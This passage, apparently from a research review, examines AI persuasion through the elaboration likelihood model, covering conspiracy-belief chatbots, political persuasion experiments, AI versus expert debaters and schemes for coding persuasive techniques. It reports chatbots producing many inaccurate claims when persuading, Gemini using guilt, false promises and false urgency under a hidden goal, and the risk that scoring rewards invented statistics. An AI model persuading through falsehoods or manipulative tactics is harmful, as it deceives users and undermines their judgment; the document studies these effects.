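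It is less clear whether the participants reasoned badly. By Bayes' rule, hearing a case for a theory supports it only if people would be more likely to hear that case if the theory were true than if it were false. In the experiments with both kinds of chatbot, participants heard a side chosen at random, and most of the models could produce an impressive case for either. Someone who knew this would hardly change their mind, except where they could confirm a particular claim. But participants didn't know that the chatbot could just as easily have argued the opposite. If chatbots had mostly given them accurate answers before, they had some reason to trust this one.

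In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the chatbot would try to change their minds barely affected the result. That warning is weaker than it sounds, because knowing that someone wants to persuade you is not in itself a reason to discount what they say. A doctor may want to persuade a patient to stop smoking because the evidence supports it. The patient should discount the advice if the doctor would have argued for smoking just as fluently on request.

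Even the conversations that argued for the truth may have been manipulative. In 2024 the chatbot was instructed to "very effectively persuade" people. On Klenk's view, it could have been manipulating them even if its claims were accurate, because it might have used other methods if they had seemed likely to work better. The version instructed only to inform people avoids most of this objection, and it reduced conspiracy beliefs just as much.

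### Objections from the transcripts

In Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, communication researchers argue that experiments like these neglect what users think they are talking to. They identify four things that researchers rarely measure:

- users' mental models, meaning what they assume the AI knows and whose interests it serves
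- the human qualities they attribute to it, including unflattering ones
- their informal theories of how it works
- their ability to judge where its claims come from

Wardle and colleagues read the transcripts from the 2024 study and found that some participants who resisted the chatbot treated it as a gullible person. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another was "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses". Wardle and colleagues warn that if people judge the speaker before the argument, researchers may attribute to the argument an effect that comes from the person's relationship with the chatbot.

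They also question whether the experiments tested a single treatment. The chatbot wrote about 1.4 million words from one paragraph of instructions, and each conversation depended on what the participant wrote. The transcripts contain many open questions, affirmations and summaries of the participant's views. These are techniques from a style of counselling called motivational interviewing, which nobody had told the chatbot to use.

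The component tests address part of this criticism, since an experiment can vary the instructions without controlling every sentence. Conversations with far less rapport worked as well as the original, and Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference when people thought they were talking to a human expert. But averages can hide opposite reactions in different people, and other results support the critics. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, belief fell by 2.1 points more for each step of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Belief still fell by almost 11 points among people with fairly low trust, so trust helped but wasn't essential. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, so trust also made them more vulnerable to false theories. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, telling people that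 ChatGPT favoured the opposing party made it less persuasive, so beliefs about an AI system can also change how well it persuades.

The transcripts can't establish why people resisted, because someone who has already decided to reject an argument may call the chatbot naive afterwards. Some of the remarks are better objections than the label "negative anthropomorphism" suggests. One participant complained that the AI could not see nuance and took anything in writing as the truth. Another questioned the evidence rather than the chatbot's character, and was "not as quick to trust official government sources as being proof of transparency". Official statements are poor evidence against a theory that officials are hiding the truth, for anyone who takes that theory seriously. The chatbot would have had to find evidence that did not depend on officials' honesty, or first give the participant a reason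 to trust them.

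## AI persuaders as tests of the two routes

The experiments on conspiracy theories mostly varied what a chatbot argued. Other researchers have varied whether the chatbot converses, how many claims it makes and how fast it writes, and some have compared it with skilled human persuaders. These experiments are far larger than the classic ELM experiments, and one team thinks its results may mean the ELM needs revising.

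### Conversation as a way to raise elaboration

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on politics in school classrooms with 1,819. OpenAI's GPT-4 argued against the view each participant started with, using one of four strategies:

- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the participant's background and politics
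- a six-turn conversation in which it gave arguments
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it offered no new arguments and asked questions that might lead people to persuade themselves

Control groups read or chatted about board games.

Argyle and colleagues expected the strategies to work better in that order, partly because conversation should make people think more. Instead, nearly all of them moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect on views about immigration. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message, although the experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points. Argyle and colleagues suggest that theories of elaboration and customisation may need to be revised or even replaced, but they warn against overinterpreting the results.

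The warning is justified, because the ELM predicts that more thought widens the gap between strong and weak arguments, not that it always makes a message more persuasive. Suppose a single message raises support by 5 points when its arguments are strong and by 1 point when they are weak. If a conversation makes people think harder, the figures might become 7 and −1:

Single message: (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3

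Conversation: (7 − 1) ÷ 2 = 3

If a chatbot used strong and weak arguments equally, conversation would seem to make it no more persuasive, even if elaboration had doubled the effect of argument strength. Argyle and colleagues couldn't have detected this, because they kept the content of the arguments similar across the four strategies. That was a sensible way to isolate the effect of conversation, but it left out the comparison between strong and weak arguments that is needed to test the ELM's prediction.

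The participants were also hearing the case against their own side on a divisive subject, so any extra thought may have gone into objections. It isn't clear that the conversations made them think more, since none of the questions they answered afterwards measured this, and people can type six short replies without thinking carefully. According to the ELM, careful thought makes attitude changes last longer, but these experiments had no follow-up to test whether the changes lasted.

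### The number of claims

Conversation did help in a larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it added 2.9. With the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6.

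This doesn't establish that replying to people makes them think harder. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so participants also read much more than 200 words. A fairer comparison would give some people the same amount of text without letting them reply.

The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. An instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Deep canvassing, a technique for drawing out people's own experiences, and appeals to the listener's moral values both did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the models personal information about the participants added less than half a point.

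Hackenburg and colleagues then counted 466,769 checkable factual claims. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade better, and each extra claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the researchers randomly assigned the strategies, not the number of claims, so other effects of the strategies could explain this link. For example, a model told to use evidence may also sound more confident or stay closer to the subject.

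Still, factual claims mattered in other experiments too. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that in a study of voters by Lin and colleagues, chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers prevented them from using facts.

More claims often meant less accurate ones. When told to use information, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 got 62 per cent of its claims right, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions. Such conversations contained 22.1 claims, 29.7 per cent of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6, with 16 per cent inaccurate. In false claims per conversation, that is roughly:

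Most persuasive: 22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6

Average: 5.6 × 0.16 ≈ 0.9

Hackenburg and colleagues think the false claims were probably a by-product of generating so much information. When they told one model to make facts up, it did not become more persuasive. That is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Champion debaters and a slowed-down AI

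In 2025 it was still unclear whether language models were more persuasive than humans. For *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) searched for experiments up to May that year and found seven that qualified, with 17,422 participants. The average difference between models and humans was a negligible 0.02 standard deviations. But results varied a lot between studies, and seven of the 12 comparisons used single messages, mostly from models as old as GPT-3.

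Hölbling and colleagues tentatively suggest that language models are stronger on the central route because they rely on analysis, while humans are stronger on the peripheral route because they are better at emotion and personal connection. But the route depends on the audience, and a reader may be impressed by an analytical style without following the analysis.

The average was soon out of date. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people who had a record of persuading others. Researchers at Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute led the study, which covered 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, each participant discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, without being told whether their partner was human.

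The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points more than a non-political chat did. By the same measure, elite debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, professional canvassers by 6.9, and ordinary people recruited online by 4.7. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000.

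The researchers then invited the debaters back, and 43 returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their old conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Meanwhile, in some of the AI's conversations, the researchers limited it to writing about as briefly and slowly as a debater.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds to reply | Points behind unrestricted AI |
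|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The restrictions removed the AI's advantage. The restricted AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, give or take about 1.7 points. The debaters had improved by a point since their first attempt, but that could easily be due to chance. Because the researchers limited length and speed together, we don't know which limit mattered more.

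The restrictions also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore attribute the AI's lead to the amount of information it can deliver.

The debaters' own figures complicate this explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent, which implies a rise from about 3 to 4.6. So the coached debaters matched the restricted AI with well under half as many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims, which means that each doubling should add about the same amount. If the fall from 37 claims to 12 cost the AI 4.2 points, the debaters should have trailed the restricted AI by:

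4.2 × log(12 ÷ 4.6) ÷ log(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.6 points

In fact the debaters didn't trail it at all. This arithmetic is rough, but it suggests they had some advantage that a count of factual claims doesn't measure. They may have chosen better facts, and they may also have argued from principle. "It is unfair to tax people twice", for example, is an argument but contains no fact to check.

### Weighing claims or counting them

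Thirty-seven claims might persuade someone through the central route, if they weigh each claim, or through the peripheral route, if they see a long list and assume the case must be strong. In Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 experiment, students with little at stake used the number of arguments as a cue in this way. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that their data can't separate these explanations. They add a third, that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing.

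Some of their results suggest that people weighed the arguments. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, so people weren't just impressed by length. Restricting the AI also lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much. But someone swayed by the number of claims might also say that a long list contained strong arguments.

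Other results appear to suggest that participants counted claims rather than weighing them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also hardly more likely to suspect their partner of lying or inventing things when more of its claims were false (r = 0.05). But people can weigh a false claim carefully, as students with a stake apparently did with the invented test results in the razor advertisement.

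A flood of claims could also work by leaving people too little opportunity to object, as distraction does. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if so, the AI's effects should have faded faster than the humans'. When they contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI had kept a larger share of its effect, but this is only slight evidence against the distraction explanation. The humans' remaining effect could have been anywhere from about −1 to 2 points, so it is unclear whose influence faded faster. Participants could also take their time over a long message, unlike students trying to read beside a loud conversation.

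In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a flood of information more directly. Theory of mind is the ability to understand other people's beliefs and desires. In their game, a persuader wants a target to choose one of three policies, and the target lacks four facts about the policies. Learning only two of these facts would lead the target to choose the persuader's preferred policy, but learning all four would lead the target to choose a different one. A persuader who reveals everything to a perfectly rational target will therefore fail.

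OpenAI's model o3 did no better than chance against a rational computer program when it had to find out the program's information and preferences, whereas human persuaders did better than chance. o3 tended to reveal facts before asking enough questions. When the targets were people acting on their own preferences and the persuader couldn't see those preferences, o3 succeeded in 43 per cent of games and human persuaders in 37 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In these games o3 revealed about twice as many facts as the human persuaders did. Across all its games with people acting on their own preferences, o3 succeeded 66 per cent of the time, but the same messages would have persuaded the rational program in only 12 per cent of games.

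That gap doesn't necessarily show that people fail to weigh what they read. The program couldn't change its values, but a person may discover a good reason to care more about safety or public trust. The researchers also inferred people's preferences from a short survey, and only 41 of o3's games with these targets remained after exclusions.

Moore and colleagues propose repeating the comparison while varying whether the target takes the central or the peripheral route. They think humans may do better than o3 with reflective targets, because humans can tailor an argument to what someone believes and wants. They acknowledge that tailoring isn't essential, since a stock argument can also be a good one. The proposed experiment would still deliberately vary how much the audience thinks, which most experiments on AI persuasion don't do.

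### An experiment to separate the explanations

A test of the flood of claims would need to vary the number of claims and their quality independently. Researchers could prepare a pool of true claims about a policy and ask judges to sort them by a standard of good argument. The strong claims would give real support to the policy. The weak ones would be just as specific but have little bearing on it, such as the year in which a ministry opened. A chatbot would then work a randomly chosen set into its conversation with each person:

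- six strong claims
- the same six, plus 18 weak ones
- 24 strong claims
- six strong claims about whatever the person had earlier said mattered most to them

The table gives invented figures for how many points each set would raise support under each explanation.

| Explanation | Six strong | Six strong, 18 weak | 24 strong | Six strong, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People count the claims | 4 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
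| People weigh each claim | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| People need one claim that suits them | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

The second column is the most informative. If adding 18 nearly irrelevant facts makes a message much more persuasive, people are not assessing each fact on its merits. If the extra facts make it less persuasive, people have probably noticed how weak they are. All three explanations predict that 24 strong claims will beat six, which is why existing experiments haven't settled the question.

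The researchers should also vary involvement, as Moore and colleagues suggest. They could tell half the participants that they will have to defend their opinion to someone who knows the subject, and ask the other half to keep a long number in mind. The first group may well weigh the claims while the second counts them. Even an attentive person might weigh the first few claims and then start counting, so it would help to vary whether the strong claims come early or late. To test the distraction explanation, the researchers could have the chatbot deliver the same 24 claims either in a few long messages or in shorter ones with a pause for objections after each.

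Four sets of claims and two levels of involvement make eight groups. With 1,000 people in each, the experiment would be much smaller than the 2025 study.

### From paid surveys to real campaigns

Nearly all these participants were paid. Argyle and colleagues required six turns. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) let people leave after two turns and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven, so many people evidently didn't mind talking politics with a chatbot. But they had already set aside time for a survey. Nature Asia (2025), summarising the study by Lin and colleagues, adds that the study's participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that it is unclear whether the effects would occur in real politics.

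Some experiments have measured real actions. In the last part of the 2026 debater study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that humans keep the advantage in personal connection. About four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation.

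Factual claims may also matter less for action than for opinion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used chatbots to ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Providing information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Across the eight strategies, attitude change was only weakly correlated with signing (r = 0.18), though a correlation based on so few strategies is very imprecise.

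The chatbots changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, but gained signatures mainly among people who already did. Supporters may have needed a prompt to act more than another reason to agree. The results are therefore not clear evidence against the ELM's claim that attitudes based on careful thought predict behaviour better. To test that claim, researchers would have to compare people whose attitudes had changed equally but who had thought about the petition to different degrees.

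Campaigns have begun to use such systems outside surveys. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes companies training bots to sound like a candidate and exchange texts with thousands of voters at once. People in the business disagree about whether this will transform campaigning or just automate a limited and annoying tool. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that by October campaigns were using AI texting mainly to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them.

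How much this matters depends on how many people reply. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters, 2 per cent of them have a full conversation, and each of those moves by 13 points. The average change among everyone the campaign texted is about a quarter of a point:

0.02 × 13 = 0.26

A short message that moves its readers by 6 points would have a slightly larger average effect across all voters if 5 per cent of them read it (0.05 × 6 = 0.30). In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran simulations that included the cost of reaching people. They estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. They still doubted that chatbots posed a substantial threat to democracy at the time, because it was hard to get large numbers of people to talk to a chatbot.

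Voters who do reply may also read differently from survey participants. Someone who gets a 300-word text on a crowded bus has less reason and less opportunity to weigh its claims than someone at a desk who has agreed to take part in a study. The text may therefore persuade the bus passenger by its length, if at all, and the study participant by its content. People who reply to a candidate's bot are probably already more sympathetic to the candidate, which leaves less room to change their minds but makes them easier to mobilise. A campaign could measure the bot's influence by randomly choosing which voters on a list it contacts, then surveying everyone on the list, including those who deleted the message.

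## Sorting AI messages into central and peripheral strategies

A randomised experiment can measure how persuasive a message is, but running one for every AI system would be slow and expensive. Some researchers instead identify the techniques in the messages, such as logical argument or flattery, and assign each to the central or peripheral route. Identifying techniques can work reasonably well, but assigning them to routes goes wrong when researchers infer from the text alone how people processed it, because the ELM's routes describe what happens in the reader.

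### How researchers code a message

Researchers usually start coding with a list of defined techniques. Human annotators label a sample of texts, compare their labels and settle disagreements. If there are thousands of texts, researchers often have a language model label the rest, after checking its labels against the human ones.

A common measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

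kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each sort 100 comments into 90 emotional ones and 10 reasoned ones. If they sorted at random in those proportions, they would agree on about 82 comments (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they actually agree on 90, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A high kappa means annotators apply the definitions in the same way, but the definitions may miss what the researchers want to study. For example, two people could agree perfectly on which comments contain exclamation marks without learning who had thought carefully.

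One message can also combine techniques, such as citing statistics and telling a personal story. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) therefore used GPT-5.1 to judge separately whether a reply appealed to logic and whether it appealed to emotion. A reply with both labels does not obviously belong to either the central or the peripheral route.

### Unprompted persuasion in everyday conversations

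In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasion in conversations where the user had not asked for it. They took ten popular posts from each of four Reddit forums, on mental health, marketing, politics and simple explanations, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. Language models played both sides of 6,000 conversations. The simulated users replied in 15 styles, such as venting or arguing, and the AI was Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 or DeepSeek V3. The AI had instructions to be persuasive in half of the conversations, and the main results come from the other half.

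Gemini 2.5 Flash also did the coding, choosing up to three techniques per reply from a list of 40. It found at least one technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 AI replies and in 63.4 per cent of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9 per cent of the AI replies and 22.6 per cent of the human comments. The table shows the largest differences.

| Technique | AI rate minus human rate (percentage points) |
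|---|---|
| Logical appeal | +46.3 |
| Framing | +29.4 |
| Prompting reflection | +18.6 |
| Evidence | +11.2 |
| Building an alliance with the user | +9.4 |
| Encouragement | +9.1 |
| Testimony from non-experts | −7.8 |
| Appeal to negative emotion | −10.3 |

Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that AI models lean towards the central route, using logic and evidence, while human writers lean towards the peripheral route, using emotion, testimony and social norms. Their figures only partly support this, because the models also did more framing, encouraging and alliance-building than people. In conversations about mental health, 53.1 per cent of the models' replies contained encouragement. Length may explain some of the gap, since a reply of several paragraphs has room for more techniques than a one-line comment.

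The audit also defines persuasion very broadly. In one example the researchers gave the annotating model, an explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings counts as a logical appeal. By that standard almost any helpful explanation is persuasion, so finding persuasion in nearly every reply is weak evidence that the models were trying to influence anyone.

The individual labels are rough too. Two experts coded 53 AI replies, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.85 across all decisions but 0.60 when averaged over techniques, probably because they disagreed more about the rare ones. In 98 per cent of replies, Gemini found at least one technique that the experts had marked. But its precision was only 58 per cent, so roughly four in ten of its labels may have been ones neither expert chose.

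Models instructed to persuade appealed to logic more often than those without such instructions, in 77.4 per cent of cases, while prompts for users to reflect fell from about 21 per cent to 3.7 per cent. The most typical "central" technique therefore became more common when the models were trying to persuade, which counts against treating it as a sign of respect for the user's judgment.

### Scoring logic, credibility and emotion

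*Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores texts with word lists and simple rules, so anyone can trace a score back to particular words. Its 55 features fall into 15 groups under three headings from Aristotle: logos (logic and evidence), ethos (the speaker's credibility) and pathos (emotion). The paper links logos to the central route, and ethos and pathos mainly to the peripheral route.

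Many features use this formula, where r is the number of matches per 100 words:

score = 1 − e^(−0.5r)

Two matches give a score of about 0.63 and eight give 0.98, so the first few matches count most. To test the index, Gong and colleagues gave people pairs of texts, one high-scoring and one low-scoring, and asked which showed more of the quality being scored. People agreed with the index in 86.2 per cent of 289 comparisons. The index seems to be a good measure of style. Gong and colleagues say that it does not establish whether a claim is true or an argument valid, and that it measures choices in the text, not how readers respond to them.

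The headings can't stand in for the routes because their word lists overlap. "According to" counts as evidence under logos, as authority under ethos and as propaganda under pathos. "Hour" counts as specificity under logos and as urgency under pathos. A message such as "According to the pharmacist, you should take the second tablet within the hour" therefore scores under all three headings, though it is just a useful instruction.

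The index also predicts people's opinions of arguments better than it predicts changes in their attitudes. In one data set, it picked the argument that people found more convincing 77.5 per cent of the time. In data from an experiment that measured attitudes before and after an argument, its accuracy was 53.3 per cent. Only about a third of those cases counted as persuasion, so always answering "not persuaded" would have been right about two-thirds of the time. The index's low accuracy in that experiment is unsurprising if attitude change depends heavily on the reader.

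### Angry comments about AI-generated rumours

Coding what readers write seems a more direct way to study the routes than coding what persuaders write. For *Analyzing the persuasion mechanism of AI-generated rumors via the elaboration likelihood model*, Hou (2025) collected comments on AI-generated rumours from Chinese platforms, including Douyin and Bilibili, in July 2024. One rumour claimed that the Hanging Monastery, an ancient cliffside temple, had collapsed.

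Two coders classified 11,942 comments as central or peripheral. Central comments gave evidence, questioned the source or discussed wider causes. Peripheral comments mainly expressed emotion, simply agreed, appealed to an authority or majority, or attacked someone. The coders classified 90.5 per cent of the comments as peripheral, and three-quarters of those mainly expressed emotion. Hou argues that realistic AI content makes people less able and less motivated to think carefully.

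The coders agreed closely (kappa = 0.89), but the comments are poor evidence about how the rumours persuaded people, because many of the angry commenters had not believed the rumour and so had not been persuaded through either route. One demanded that the authorities "strictly investigate and punish this type of garbage!!!!"

Very similar comments also ended up in different categories. A complaint that the penalty for spreading rumours "is too light" counted as deep thinking, but a demand for severe punishment counted as emotional expression, even though it gave the reason that fake news would otherwise be everywhere. Waiting for an official announcement counted as peripheral, but it is a sensible response for someone who can't check the monastery in person.

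People also leave most of their reasoning out of a public comment. A viewer may notice that the shadows in a video are wrong, conclude that it is fake, and write only "Shameful!" Suppose that 38 per cent of commenters had thought carefully and a quarter of them wrote down their reasoning. Coders would then classify 9.5 per cent of comments as central, exactly the share that Hou found:

0.38 × 0.25 = 0.095

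Hou acknowledges that comments can't directly measure thought, and that people who comment may be more emotional than those who don't. Angry comments are also common under other news, and the study has no comparison with rumours made without AI, so it can't show that realistic AI content caused the pattern.

### Why a text doesn't reveal the route

Besides motivation and ability, the route can depend on whether people realise that someone is trying to persuade them. In an example from Hölbling and colleagues, followers who know that an influencer is being paid may question a recommendation that others accept because they like the influencer.

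An emotional response may be part of careful thought. A parent frightened by a warning about a medicine, for example, may well read the leaflet more closely. Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, cite research in which curiosity, confusion and surprise led people to engage more deeply with information. They had language models rate Reddit replies on eight qualities, then used the ratings to predict which replies had changed the original poster's mind. One of the best predictors was how interesting a reply would be if true, which they treat as a sign of such emotions. They didn't measure how hard the posters had thought, so this is only indirect evidence that emotion was part of careful thought.

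Evidence can work as a cue. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that people trusted AI answers with one citation more than answers with none, but trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. That would make sense if a citation merely makes an answer look well researched. However, people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, so some of them probably looked at what the citations were. A scheme that counts citations as evidence would not separate these readers from those who only noticed that a citation was there.

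An experiment by Moore and colleagues suggests that people persuaded by a scattershot message weren't necessarily careless. Participants played a role with assigned preferences. When OpenAI's o3 couldn't see those preferences, it persuaded people in 51 per cent of games, though the same messages would have persuaded a rational computer program in only 2 per cent. Yet judged by their assigned preferences, people across the whole experiment never chose a worse option than the program would have, and in 19 per cent of games they chose a better one. Sometimes the option the persuader favoured was also good for them, or left them no worse off.

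### One reply, two readers

Poungpeth and colleagues open with an invented exchange in which a student says that depression is making it hard to finish assignments and that nobody understands. The AI expresses sympathy and says that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode. It adds that a recent survey found a 40 per cent rise in demand for campus counselling, and recommends checking whether the university offers mental health accommodations. Poungpeth and colleagues label the first figure social proof and the second evidence-based persuasion.

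Imagine two students, Maya and Dan, receive this reply and both decide to apply for accommodations. Maya has missed two deadlines and considers whether extensions would help. She had worried that her situation was too unusual for anyone to understand, and the 20 million figure gives her a reason to doubt that. Dan is exhausted and doesn't take in what either figure refers to. He applies because the reply sounds expert when it quotes a survey.

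Maya took the central route and Dan took the peripheral one, which is the reverse of what the labels imply. Maya reasoned about the "social proof", while Dan treated the "evidence" only as a cue. No annotator could discover this from the reply.

A third student might examine the evidence more closely and find that it doesn't support the advice. Growing demand for counselling doesn't show that accommodations help, and could just mean longer waiting lists. The advice is still sensible, because asking about accommodations takes little effort and they may help a great deal. Dan was right to follow it, even though he hadn't thought about the figures.

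### What coding is good for

Coding can describe and compare how AI systems write. In the audit, Claude Sonnet 4 used evidence more than the average model, and Qwen3 used more affirmation and positive emotion. These differences would matter to anyone choosing a model for a student support service. Coding can also help experimenters check that two messages differ only as intended.

Sorting AI messages by strategy can flag tactics that are objectionable whatever their effect. A false promise, for example, is wrong even if the user sees through it. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model search Gemini 3 Pro's replies about public policy for eight such tactics, including guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only a hidden goal. But the number of tactics was a poor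 predictor of their success. In the policy experiments, the two versions of Gemini did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs, and conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change.

Coding an AI's messages can't show that it respects people's reason. The Persuasion Index would give an invented statistic the same score as a true one, so rewarding a model for high logos scores might train it to make up surveys. Checking the facts would help, but a model could still mislead people by leaving out an important truth, as Anna did about the flood barrier.

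*CogenPVG* (2026), a system that generates persuasive videos, turns the two routes into criteria for content. It uses standards of critical thinking for the central route, and ease of processing and emotional appeal for the peripheral one. Applying the critical-thinking standards may improve a script, but it doesn't make the viewer think critically about it.

### Adding measures of the reader

Hou suggests showing people controlled AI content and measuring their attitudes, mental effort and emotions. These measures would help, though people can think hard about the wrong thing. A more direct test would vary how well the evidence supports the conclusion while holding constant everything that an annotator codes.

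For the counselling reply, researchers could write two versions with one survey figure each. One would include the finding that students with extended deadlines were 30 per cent less likely to drop a course, and the other would include the 40 per cent rise in demand for counselling. Annotators would label both figures as evidence, but only the first is of much use in judging whether accommodations help.

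Suppose that, among students with plenty of time and a personal stake, the relevant figure raises willingness to apply by 12 points and the other raises it by 4, a gap of 8. Among ordinary users of the chatbot, the gap is only 2. If everyone either weighs the figure as the first group did or ignores what it is about, the share of ordinary users who weigh it is:

2 ÷ 8 = 0.25

Real readers won't divide so neatly, but the estimate would at least be based on how they responded to the content. Asking them to list their thoughts right after reading could show whether they had considered their deadlines, as Maya did, or had mainly noticed that the reply sounded expert, as Dan did. They should also rate their confidence in those thoughts, since confidence can widen the gap too.

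Researchers could also record who opens the survey that the reply cites, but clicks alone are hard to interpret. One student may open it to weigh the figure, and another because they distrust chatbots. Maya may not open it because she already knows that she has missed two deadlines.
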